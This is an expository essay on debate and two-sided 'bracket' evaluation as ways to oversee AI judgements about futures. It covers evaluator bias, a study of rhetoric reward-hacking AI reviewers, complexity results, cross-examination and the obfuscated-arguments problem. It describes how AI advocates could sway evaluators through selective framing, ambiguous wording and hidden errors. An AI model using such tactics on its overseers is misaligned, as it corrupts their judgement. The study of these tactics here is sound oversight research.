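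The judge's generosity cancels out only if the question includes something else that the same judge will be generous to. The people in charge could pick a reference future that they regard as barely acceptable, fix its description in advance, and ask whether the new future is at least as good. The comparison removes the shared generosity, and the new future can't win just by being the better of two bad futures, because the reference was chosen to be acceptable. A bracket can use the same method. Suppose the reference future in the example at the start of this section deserves exactly 60. The generous evaluator gives it 65 but gives only 62 to the new future after the critic's account, so the rule no longer approves the new future.

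The reference future also needs a description, and whoever writes it can make the standard easy or hard to meet by choosing what to include. But people need to write it only once, so they can examine it far more carefully than any single account. The comparison also does not remove any bias that favours the new future in particular, and an advocate trained on the evaluator's reactions would look for that sort of bias.

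### What "at least 60" means without an answer key

After a debate about which digit is in a picture, somebody can check the answer by looking at the picture, but there is no similar way to check what score a future merits. The simplest interpretation of "this future merits at least 60" is that it predicts the score the evaluator will give at the end of the debate. On that interpretation, the correct answer is whatever score the debaters can get the evaluator to give, so a debater can make its own answer true by manipulating the evaluator.

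Irving and Askell suggest a better target. They note that a person's immediate answer to a question about values can be wrong for reasons including prejudice, ignorance of the subject, and lack of time or ability to work through a large problem. They take the right answer to be the one the person would give after having their biases pointed out, with all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they liked. Philosophers call this end state reflective equilibrium. A "yes" to the threshold question would then mean that the person would rate the future at 60 or more after such reflection, and a "no" that they would rate it lower.

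The answer depends on the person or group, because Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reflection. They also warn that people may not have a consistent set of values underneath their errors. For some futures, reflection might therefore never settle on a score, or might settle on 50 or 70 depending on which argument came first. Neither "yes" nor "no" would then be true, so a procedure that can return "undecided" has an advantage over one that must pick a winner.

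This definition gives researchers a goal but no way to check whether they have met it. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not, then moving gradually towards questions about values. For the harder cases, they look for partial checks. They describe an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, using names that sounded either White or African American. Otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on the name. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. Irving and Askell wonder whether a few steps of debate would reduce the discrimination, since judges might find it plainly racist to argue against an applicant because of their name.

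The same kind of check works for futures. Nobody knows what score the monitored city deserves, but the score should not rise when the writer makes a flat sentence rousing without changing its content, or when the writer adds a massacre. An evaluator who fails such a check is unreliable, but one who passes may still be five points too generous, because the check compares scores with each other and a constant bias raises them all equally.

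Irving and Askell also hope to show that some debate procedures work better than others. They suspect that a result such as "debate structure A is reliably better than debate structure B" is more likely to remain true for advanced AI than a claim that A finds the truth with 90% confidence. That seems reasonable, but the better of two procedures may still not be good enough to rely on.

### The same papers in opposing tones

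Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran a check of this kind on scientific papers, in an experiment that is also close to bracketing with separate reading. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with twenty from each of six bands of human rating. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in twelve ways, pushing six features of its rhetoric in a favourable or an unfavourable direction. They were instructed to preserve the methods, the reported values and the findings. Five AI reviewers rated each version on its own, on a scale up to 10, without knowing how it had been rewritten.

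| Feature | Favourable version | Change in rating | Unfavourable version | Change in rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses the reported comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | Assertive about what is new | +0.19 | Cautious | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Broad | +0.14 | Tied to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Signposted | +0.19 | Worked into the narrative | +0.05 | 0.14 |
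| Technical language | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest average gap is equivalent to about six points on a 100-point scale, which can easily change a verdict. Li and colleagues count a rating of 6 or more as a weak acceptance. The share of ratings at or above that level differed by 13 percentage points between the two evidence versions and by 12 between the two novelty versions. When Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, one reviewer, GPT-5 mini, gave the papers an average of 5.91 when they were cautious about novelty and 6.67 when they were assertive. A threshold of 6 falls between those averages, so the difference in tone would produce an undecided bracket.

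A real advocate and critic would probably open a much wider gap, because they may leave facts out and would have trained on the evaluator's reactions, whereas these rewriters had to keep the findings and were only following an instruction. The writer's skill already made a difference. When Li and colleagues had each model apply all six favourable changes at once, the average rating under the standard reviewing instructions rose by 0.29 for Opus 4.8 and by only 0.02 for GPT-5.5. However, an automatic check covered only things like citations, labels and code, so some rewrites may have changed a paper's substance, which may explain part of the gap.

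The reviewers mostly agreed on which of a paper's two rewrites was better, but not on whether it was better than the original. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its rating after a rewrite in either direction. This drop cancels out when the two rewrites are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with a threshold.

The experiment also contains a large shared bias. Li and colleagues repeated all the reviews with stricter instructions, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, from above the acceptance mark to well below it. The order of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of ratings. The stricter instructions did not make the reviewers consistently less sensitive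 to rhetoric. The gap for scope stayed at about 0.4, while the gap for evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

Human ratings of the same papers provide an imperfect outside standard. Under the standard instructions, all five AI reviewers gave higher ratings than the human reviewers, by an average of 0.42 to 2.93 points. Under the strict instructions, three were slightly harsher than the humans, and one, Qwen 3.5 Flash, nearly matched the human average, at 4.80 against 4.78. But its rating of a typical paper still differed from the human rating by 1.28 points. Operators can correct the shared bias by subtracting an evaluator's average generosity, but the errors on individual cases remain.

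The reviewers' first ratings also show why a single reading near the threshold is weak evidence. Under the standard instructions, papers that a reviewer had originally rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points when the evidence was framed favourably, whereas papers originally rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19 with the same framing. Li and colleagues think this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. A future that has just cleared the threshold may similarly have done so because its reader happened to rate it high, and a second reader of the critic's account would often rate it lower.

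### When people see both sides

The formula *v + b* leaves out that a second option can change how much a fact matters to human evaluators. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee published an experiment in which people put a price on second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The intact dictionary got higher offers when each person saw only one, but people who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Hsee argued that hardly anybody knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare, whereas a torn cover looks bad on its own.

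In Hsee's "joint evaluation", people compare two options. In joint reading, the evaluator compares two accounts of a single future, so Hsee's result is mainly a warning about scoring one future at a time. "Eleven years since the last murder" is hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionary example, while "couples quarrel in whispers" is easy to judge, like the torn cover. A critic would therefore benefit from choosing flaws that need no comparison, and the evaluator may give too little weight to large numbers in either account. One remedy is to require each account to put a familiar figure next to every number, such as the murder rate of the evaluator's own city.

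Political scientists have studied something closer to joint reading. In survey experiments, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault framed issues such as a rally by an extremist group in terms of free speech, public safety, or both. People who heard only one frame tended to move toward the side it favored, while those who heard both were more likely to take the side that fitted their general values. Dennis Chong and James Druckman later varied the strength of the frames. They found that opposing frames tend to cancel out when they are about equally strong, but a strong frame usually has more influence than a weak one, even if people hear the weak one more often.

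Reading the two accounts together can therefore undo much of the effect of selective description, but only if they are about equally persuasive. If the advocate has found a strong account and the critic a weak one, the joint score will lean towards approval, and someone who sees only the score cannot detect the imbalance. Joint reading also brings people back to their own values, but their answer may still differ from the one they would reach after reflection.

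## What the complexity results for debate imply for one-shot accounts

Irving and colleagues base much of their hope for short debates on an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Complexity theorists have also studied contests in which each side sends a single message, and their results suggest how much of debate's power remains when neither side can reply.

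### A fast judge and unlimited provers

In the analogy, a computer program *H* takes the place of the human judge. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs for a question *n* symbols long is at most about a fixed power of *n*, such as *n²* or *n³*. That is too few to try every text of *n* binary digits, which would take 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 100. The AI systems are provers, which have unlimited computing power and send messages to a judge that has no reason to trust them.

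A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no questions that a given method can settle. The class P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. For example, it may be very hard to work out whether 200 wedding guests can sit at 20 tables with no two enemies together, but a finished seating plan is easy to check. If no such plan exists, there may be no short proof of that. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof that the judge can check.

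Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, and NP to reinforcement learning from human judgements, where people only have to recognise a good answer.

### Why each turn adds a quantifier

Suppose one prover sends a message *x* and its opponent replies with *y*. If both play as well as possible, the first prover wins exactly when there is an *x* such that for every *y* the judge says yes. The first prover chooses *x*, so one good *x* is enough, but it has to win against every reply because the opponent chooses *y*. Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. A third message adds another "there is", a fourth another "for every", and so on.

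A debate of three moves could settle whether a coastal city can build flood defences that leave residents an escape route in any storm. The advocate names a layout for the defences, the critic names a storm, and the advocate names an escape route. The judge only has to check whether that route stays dry in that storm.

| Layout | Storm | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northern | Dry | Flooded |
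| A | Southern | Flooded | Dry |
| B | Northern | Dry | Dry |
| B | Southern | Flooded | Flooded |

If the advocate opens with B, the critic names the southern storm and wins. If the advocate opens with A, it can answer the northern storm with the bridge and the southern storm with the tunnel. It therefore opens with A and wins, so the answer is yes. The judge looks at only one of the eight outcomes in the table. With a thousand each of layouts, storms and routes, there would be a billion outcomes, and the judge would still look at only one.

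Each fixed number of turns gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Two turns give the class Σ₂P, three give Σ₃P, and so on. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Such a computation can run for an exponential number of steps, but the debaters can find an error in it by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. One debater gives the final result and the state at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains an error, the first debater gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A run of a trillion steps takes about 40 exchanges. This could be useful for a simulated future, although Irving and colleagues note that it works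 only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting point always leads to the same result.

They use the same method for counting. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim between the two halves of the range, and her numbers must add up to seven. She says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent picks the upper half, which she splits in the same way, into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. He picks 13 to 16, where only 13 is prime. To keep her numbers consistent, she eventually has to say that 14, 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can check without counting anything.

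### Optimal play and a correct judge

These results assume that both sides play optimally. An advocate who overlooked layout A and opened with B would lose, and the judge would wrongly conclude that no layout works.

They also assume that the judge evaluates the final position correctly. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the tunnel floods in the southern storm under layout A, but is right about the other seven outcomes. The critic can then win against either layout by naming the southern storm, so one error in eight is enough to reverse the verdict. Many errors would do no harm, because good players never reach the positions those errors affect. But a debater that trains against a particular judge will learn to steer towards the harmful errors.

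Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect trained systems to achieve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the judge's limits need not hold debate back.

### What separate reading can decide

The bracket occupies a much lower place in this scheme. The following argument is a derivation from the definition of the bracket, not a published theorem. Take a set of futures, each of which is either good or bad, and assume that

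1. the advocate and the critic choose from the same pool of admissible accounts, and both search it perfectly;
2. the bracket never straddles the threshold *t*, so the verdict is always "approve" or "reject";
3. the verdict is always right.

If *L* and *U* are on the same side of *t*, every admissible account leads to the same verdict, because they all score between *L* and *U*. That verdict is right by assumption, so the evaluator would have reached the right verdict after reading any admissible account, even one picked at random.

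If a fast program can write one truthful account of the right length, the question is already in P. If finding out what the future contains takes a powerful system, the evaluator needs one such system, but not an opposing system or a search for the best and worst accounts. If a blank page is admissible, it gets the same score whatever the future is, so a bracket that never straddled the threshold would have to give every future the same verdict.

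In practice, brackets will often straddle the threshold, but the argument still applies to the futures on which the bracket gives a correct verdict. Reading the accounts separately therefore tests whether a verdict is robust, but it does not correct any misjudgment that a single ordinary account would have caused.

Knowing that a verdict is robust is still valuable, and the evaluator couldn't easily establish that alone. "Approve" and "reject" are both coNP-type claims, because a single overlooked account can disprove either of them. "Undecided" is the only verdict that the two accounts prove, because the critic's account scores below the threshold and the advocate's does not. People who doubt that the two systems searched well can therefore trust an "undecided", but not the other two verdicts.

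The two scores can settle more questions if the people in charge drop the three-way rule and use only one end of the bracket. Suppose they ask whether a thousand-page record of a simulated city contains a step-free route from the hospital to the harbour. An evaluator gives a score of 100 if shown the route and its page numbers, and 50 otherwise. If the route exists, the bracket is [50, 100], which leaves the question undecided at a threshold of 60, although the upper end, *U*, gives the right answer on its own. The upper end can settle NP-type questions like this one. The lower end can settle coNP-type questions, such as whether all twenty safeguards hold, because a critic can disprove this by pointing to one that fails. Both uses depend on the evaluator treating accounts as proofs. If the score is just an opinion, a high *U* shows only that somebody can persuade the evaluator.

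No other rule based on the two scores can settle much more. Seven questions of the form "is there an account that scores at least *m*?" can find *U*, just as seven debates can find a score, and seven similar questions can find *L*. If a fast program can check and score accounts, then it can settle anything that separate reading can, given the answers to fourteen NP-type questions. Separate reading is therefore within P^NP, the class of questions that a fast program can settle with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that always answers NP-type questions correctly.

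### Two independent accounts read together

Joint reading has a class of its own, called S₂P. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), a blog post, describes it in terms of two lawyers who submit written arguments to a judge, neither of whom can see what the other has written. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, and Canetti introduced the class independently. A question *q* belongs to it if there is a fast judge *J* such that

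- if the answer is yes, there is a message *y* such that for every opposing message *z*, *J(q, y, z)* = 1;
- if the answer is no, there is a message *z* such that for every opposing message *y*, *J(q, y, z)* = 0.

The side that is right must have one message that beats anything the other side could have written. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, calls such a message an irrefutable proof, and Chakaravarthy and Roy (2008) point out that only the side that is right has one.

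The definition is easier to picture as a matrix, with a row for each message the advocate could send and a column for each message the critic could send. An entry is 1 if the judge sides with the advocate after reading that pair, and 0 otherwise. Some row contains only ones if the answer is yes, and some column contains only zeros if it is no. A matrix can't have both, because the entry where the row and column meet would have to be both 1 and 0.

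But a matrix can have neither. Suppose the two sides in the flood example must write at the same time, so the advocate names the layout and the escape route before it knows which storm the critic has chosen.

| Advocate's account | Northern storm | Southern storm |
|---|---|---|
| A, leave by the bridge | 1 | 0 |
| A, leave by the tunnel | 0 | 1 |
| B, leave by the bridge | 1 | 0 |
| B, leave by the tunnel | 1 | 0 |

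No row is all ones and no column is all zeros, so the winner depends on who guesses better. The advocate could avoid guessing by writing "layout A, then the bridge if the storm comes from the north and the tunnel if it comes from the south", which wins against both storms. But if there were a million storms that each needed a different response, such a plan would take a million lines, unless a simple rule covered them all. An advocate who can reply needs only one line, for the storm the critic named.

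Joint reading is nevertheless at least as powerful as separate reading, because Russell and Sundaram proved that S₂P contains all of P^NP. Their method lets the judge find a disagreement without any replies. Suppose a verdict depends on a chain of a hundred NP-type questions, where each answer determines the next question. Both sides write out the whole chain, with a proof for every "yes", and the judge finds the first answer on which they differ. Their earlier answers match, so both sides are answering the same question at that point, and one says yes while the other says no. The side that says yes wins if its proof is valid, and otherwise the other side wins. Because the honest side's answers are all correct, it wins whatever the other side has written.

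The equivalent for accounts of a future would be to make both systems answer the same questions in the same order. This would help catch false statements but not selective description, because two truthful accounts never contradict each other, so there is no first disagreement to find.

Cai showed that S₂P lies within ZPP^NP, which puts an upper limit on what joint reading can achieve. ZPP^NP is the class of questions that a fast program can answer if it may flip coins and consult an NP oracle. The program never gives a wrong answer, though it may occasionally need to start again.

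Cai's program keeps a list of possible messages from the advocate, starting with any one of them. It queries the oracle to find out whether some message from the critic beats everything on the list. If there isn't one, the answer is yes, because a "no" would require a critic's message that beats everything. If there are only a few such messages, the program checks whether any of them beats every advocate's message. If there are many, it draws a random sample of them and searches for an advocate's message that beats the whole sample. If there is none, the answer is no. Otherwise, the message it finds very probably beats at least half of the critic's remaining messages, so adding it to the list leaves at most half of them. Even if the critic has 2ⁿ possible messages, about *n* rounds are enough.

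A contest between two systems that write one message each can therefore settle only questions that a randomized algorithm could settle with a reliable solver for NP problems. That is a modest gain compared with PSPACE.

Cai's program can give the right verdict without finding the winning message. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P*, gives evidence that finding the message is much harder. If it were no harder than reaching the verdict, Cai's limit would also apply to a class that theorists believe is larger than S₂P. The advocate and the critic may therefore have a harder task than deciding which side is right, because each has to produce its best message.

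### What a single critique adds

If the critic may read the advocate's account before writing its own, the contest's complexity rises to Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The critic then needs only a good answer to that account, rather than one message that beats every possible account.

In the last table, a critic names the southern storm after reading "layout A, leave by the bridge" and the northern storm after reading "layout A, leave by the tunnel". The critic can beat all four accounts this way, so the judge correctly concludes that none of them is safe in both storms. Accounts written independently could not settle this question. If the critic wrote first instead, the advocate would win every time, because each storm has some combination of layout and route that stays dry. Who writes last can therefore decide who wins, and it also changes which question the contest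 answers.

No one has proved that the order of writing affects the complexity class. Everything in S₂P is in Σ₂P, and Russell and Sundaram think S₂P is probably smaller, but proving that would prove that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. No one has even proved that P and PSPACE are different.

### Referees who ask questions

A refereed game is a contest in which a fast referee exchanges private messages with two opposed provers. In *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (Gutoski and Wu, 2012), completeness means that when the answer is yes, one prover can get the referee to accept with high probability, whatever the other does. Soundness means that when the answer is no, the other prover can get the referee to reject with high probability.

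If each side sends one message, the game is a randomised version of S₂P. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, note that randomness adds no computational power, even if both the players and the referee can use it. A player who chooses messages at random can do almost as well by picking with equal probability from a fairly short list.

Debate becomes much more powerful if the referee can ask each side one private question. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) describes this version, which Feige and Kilian showed reaches exactly PSPACE. Neither side sees the other's question or reply, so there is no rebuttal. A likely reason for the added power is that neither side knows which question it will get. The writer of a one-shot account can present only the most favourable part of a story, but a side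 awaiting a question has to be ready to answer for any part of it.

With enough exchanges, the game becomes more powerful than public debate. If the referee can go back and forth with both sides polynomially many times, it can settle every question in EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. Theorists don't know the game's exact power for any fixed number of turns above two. Gutoski and Wu found that if the referee finishes questioning one side before turning to the other, the game reaches only PSPACE, which repeated questioning of a single prover can already reach.

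| Procedure | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | P |
| One account, treated as a proof | NP or coNP |
| Two accounts read separately, with a verdict based only on the scores | At most P^NP |
| Two independent accounts read together | S₂P, which lies within ZPP^NP |
| One account, then a critique of it | Σ₂P |
| Public debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE |
| One private question to each side, then one answer from each | PSPACE |
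| Private exchanges with both sides, polynomially many turns | EXP |

These results assume that neither side knows the other's strategy. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) describes an undecided voter who questions a Democrat and a Republican in private, after the Republican has learned the Democrat's strategy by stealing his briefing book. The voter asks the Democrat one of two questions, and asks the Republican what the Democrat would say to both. The Republican doesn't know which question the Democrat received, so a lie about the Democrat's answers has at least an even chance of being exposed. An extension of this method lets a voter with one question for each side settle everything in NEXPTIME, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length, which is at least as large as EXP. An advocate and a critic that are copies of one model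 may similarly be able to predict each other, but this is of no use in a bracket with separate reading, where nobody asks them anything.

### How much the judge has to read

Complexity classes show which questions a judge can settle, but not how much of the judge's time it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits (binary digits) a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly. This includes bits of the original question as well as the debate.

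Their basic method has two moves. Alice writes out a complete computation, including the result of every intermediate step, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means and checks it against its two inputs. If the computation has *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits, 20 for Bob's message and 3 for checking the step.

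For harder questions, the debaters first hold a full debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have used to decide the debate, and Bob points to an error in it. Using this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. A judge cannot do much better, because any question that depends on all *n* bits of its input requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits.

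Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge must read at about 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, which is close to the minimum. If the judge's own computation took *n²* steps, or a trillion for this input, their formula would still give only 43.

By comparison, two 500-word accounts contain nearly 50,000 bits in ordinary computer text, and the evaluator reads both in full. The difference almost disappears if we count judgements instead of bits, since the bracket requires two overall judgements and Alice and Bob's method requires one small check. But the judgements are very different, because the bracket's evaluator has to form an opinion about a whole future from a short text. The number of readings stays at two for complicated futures only because the bracket doesn't promise a right answer about them. Alice and Bob's judge gets a right answer from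 one small check only because Alice has written out everything and Bob has searched all of it.

Bob needs to see Alice's text before he writes. If it had a single error in a million steps and he had to name a step blindly, he would have a one in a million chance of naming the right one. But a reader can sometimes find an error without Bob's reply by comparing two very long accounts. Suppose two accountants independently add up the same million payments and write down the running total after each one, and their final totals differ. A reader compares the two totals at the halfway line, continues in the second half if they agree there and in the first half if they don't, and keeps halving. After about 20 comparisons, the reader has found a line where the totals agree, followed by one where they differ, and only has to check one addition. The reader can do this without the accountants replying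 to each other because both wrote a million lines in a fixed format, which isn't possible in an account of a few hundred words.

### Human evaluators and questions of value

All of these classes describe how resources grow as questions get longer. A bracket limits each account to a fixed length, say ten facts, so strictly speaking none of the theorems applies to it. The theorems can show what kind of power a reply adds, but not whether one reply would help a particular person judge a particular city.

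In the theorems, the designer can also choose a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is *some* fast judge for whom debate works. But human evaluators come with their own habits of judgement, and they are often wrong even at the end of a debate, whereas the theorems assume 100% accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about science or technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.6% afterwards.

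The provers in these models also have unlimited computing power, an assumption that other work on debate relaxes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could still read so little if the provers' computing power were limited. They also leave open how the number of queries would change if some queries required a human value judgement.

Value judgements raise a further difficulty, because the halving method needs every error in the whole to show up as an error in some part. Sums and deterministic simulations meet this condition, since a wrong result must contain a wrong step that an opponent can point to. An objection to a future may not trace back to any single part. A resident might accept each of a thousand cameras and still reject a city that has all of them. A critic who had to name one wrong camera would lose the debate, even if the resident was right to reject the city.

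## Cross-examination and arguments too long to check

The halving method works only if every statement in a debate has one clear meaning and the opponent can find any error in it. Debates in ordinary English often meet neither condition. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes trials that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in place of the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, while the other defended a wrong one by any means that might work. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One example is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

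In the early trials, the debaters took turns writing short pieces of free text. These debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. In theory, the honest debater wins by steering the debate towards the faulty part of the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject by asking new ones. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections still needed an answer, and often both debaters ended up repeating the best parts of their arguments.

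Some dishonest arguments worked like selective description. The debater broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they made their own case. The team therefore had both debaters present their arguments at the same time, before either raised objections. In a bracket, the advocate and the critic likewise each write a complete account without reacting to the other's.

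The team also gave the debates more structure. Each argument now consisted of two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The rounds continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to decide.

### Shifting definitions

The new structure made questions harder to dodge, but dishonest debaters could still change what their words meant. In one debate about an iceberg in a tub of water, a debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg displaces (pushes aside) more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced stays the same and the tub doesn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater switched to whichever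 meaning suited the step under attack. The honest debater had very little space to explain the switch, and the explanations did not reliably convince judges.

The team addressed this with cross-examination. The operators save a copy of each debater when it writes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy a question and show the judge its answer. The copy has no information about the later debate, including which step the opponent plans to attack.

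In the iceberg debate, the opponent would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy usually says no, the opponent attacks the claim that the tub overflows. If it usually says yes, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The opponent can also ask the copy the same question roughly ten times and, if the answers vary, show the judge two that contradict each other.

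Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed substitutes for copying. In one, which they had not yet tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. The partner comes back knowing only the early part of the debate and the debater's notes, and uses those to answer the question.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that cross-examination between AI systems has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side could do better by switching. A debater needs its copies to give matching answers that the opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same system. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and a team loses unless its members make the same move. The other team could predict any move that teammates could agree on without talking.

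### The claim about NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXPTIME. It helps with computations too large to describe. When debaters argue about a long simulation, one of them has to give the simulation's state at the halfway point, which for a simulated city could include billions of details. The debater can only summarise that state, and the summary may fit so many exact states that the opponent can't tell which half of the simulation contains the error.

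With cross-examination, the opponent can ask early copies about single details, such as whether a certain lamp is lit at a certain moment. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to one fixed record of the simulation, and the opponent can find the wrong step in it even though nobody has written the record down. If the copies contradict each other, the judge sees the contradiction.

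The claim appears sound, but its conditions are demanding. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) repeats it, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* puts debate with cross-examination in the same class. It also fits Babai, Fortnow and Lund's theorem, from around 1990, that a fast judge can verify any "yes" answer in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't talk to each other. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that the proofs it collects for such methods give only lower bounds, so cross-examination may settle even more. But the result assumes that both sides play optimally with unlimited computing power, and that the honest debater can predict how its opponent's copies will answer.

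### A vague phrase in a one-shot account

When two systems write their accounts independently, neither can ask the other what a phrase means, so an ambiguous phrase can pass a check for truthfulness and still mislead the evaluator. Suppose the advocate of the monitored city writes that "residents control their own recordings", when they can watch the recordings but not delete them. The checker accepts the sentence because watching them is a kind of control. The evaluator assumes that residents can also delete them, and gives the city 85 instead of 70.

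The critic can do the same. In the city with street lighting and youth clubs, it might write that "residents who leave lose their homes", on the grounds that tenants' leases end when they move away. An evaluator who imagines the police seizing houses will give a much lower score, so a good future may stay undecided. The advocate's vagueness raises only *U*, so it can't get a bad future approved.

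A bracket can keep part of cross-examination. The checker could separately ask five copies of the critic what "lose their homes" means, then write their answer into the account if they agree or delete the phrase if they don't. This doesn't require an opposing system, but the checker has to guess which phrases to ask about, whereas an opponent that knows the future well would ask about the misleading one first.

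### One wrong step in a hundred

Cross-examination can make a debater commit to an argument, but it doesn't help an opponent who can't find the error in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, published later in 2020. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong, but the argument is too long for either of them to find it.

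Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine ten. If the opponent can't say where to look, the judge misses the error 90% of the time. The opponent can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of 100 steps. Finding no error in ten steps is weak evidence that the argument is correct, because this result is only 1.11 times as likely with a correct argument as with the flawed one.

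Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose both debaters know that a city will flood this century, but one of them has to argue that it will stay dry. She picks a related claim that is about 50% likely, such as "the harbour wall will hold", and argues both that it is true and that, if it is true, the city will stay dry. The first claim is false if the wall will fail and the second is false if it will hold, but neither debater knows which is the case. She can split each claim again the same way, and after seven rounds she has 128 claims, exactly one of which is false by the rules of formal logic.

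Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example, the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is wrong, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing is much easier than factoring. They are more worried about their physics questions, which, as far as they could tell, all allowed a flawed argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

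The problem is much smaller when an argument doesn't depend on every step. If a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks will find a wrong step in about 90% of the cases where it fails.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust debate only on questions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins. A judge can already settle questions in NP by treating a single account as a proof. Hidden errors therefore remove most of debate's theoretical advantage over a single written account, provided the account may be as long as the proof.

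### A false alarm and a real one

Accounts in a bracket are much shorter than that, so a long argument can go wrong in two ways. In the city with street lighting and youth clubs, *L* is 66 after an honest critic's account, above the threshold of 60. Suppose the critic instead claims that the city will run out of drinking water in thirty years, and supports this with a 100-step calculation that contains one hidden error. A checker who examines ten steps will miss the error 90% of the time. If the error is missed, the evaluator gives the city 30, and a good future stays undecided.

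Letting the advocate reply would help little if it can't find the error either. In the human trials, an argument counted as correct unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. Under that rule, a debate about the city would end in outright rejection, a worse result than "undecided".

Now suppose the water really will run out, and showing this takes a correct calculation of 100 steps. If the checker admits only claims it can confirm in full, it removes the warning. The critic's only remaining objections are high taxes and a poor view of the stars, so *L* is 66 and the rule approves a city that will have no water. The same happens if the warning stays in but the evaluator has learned to ignore alarming predictions that come without proof.

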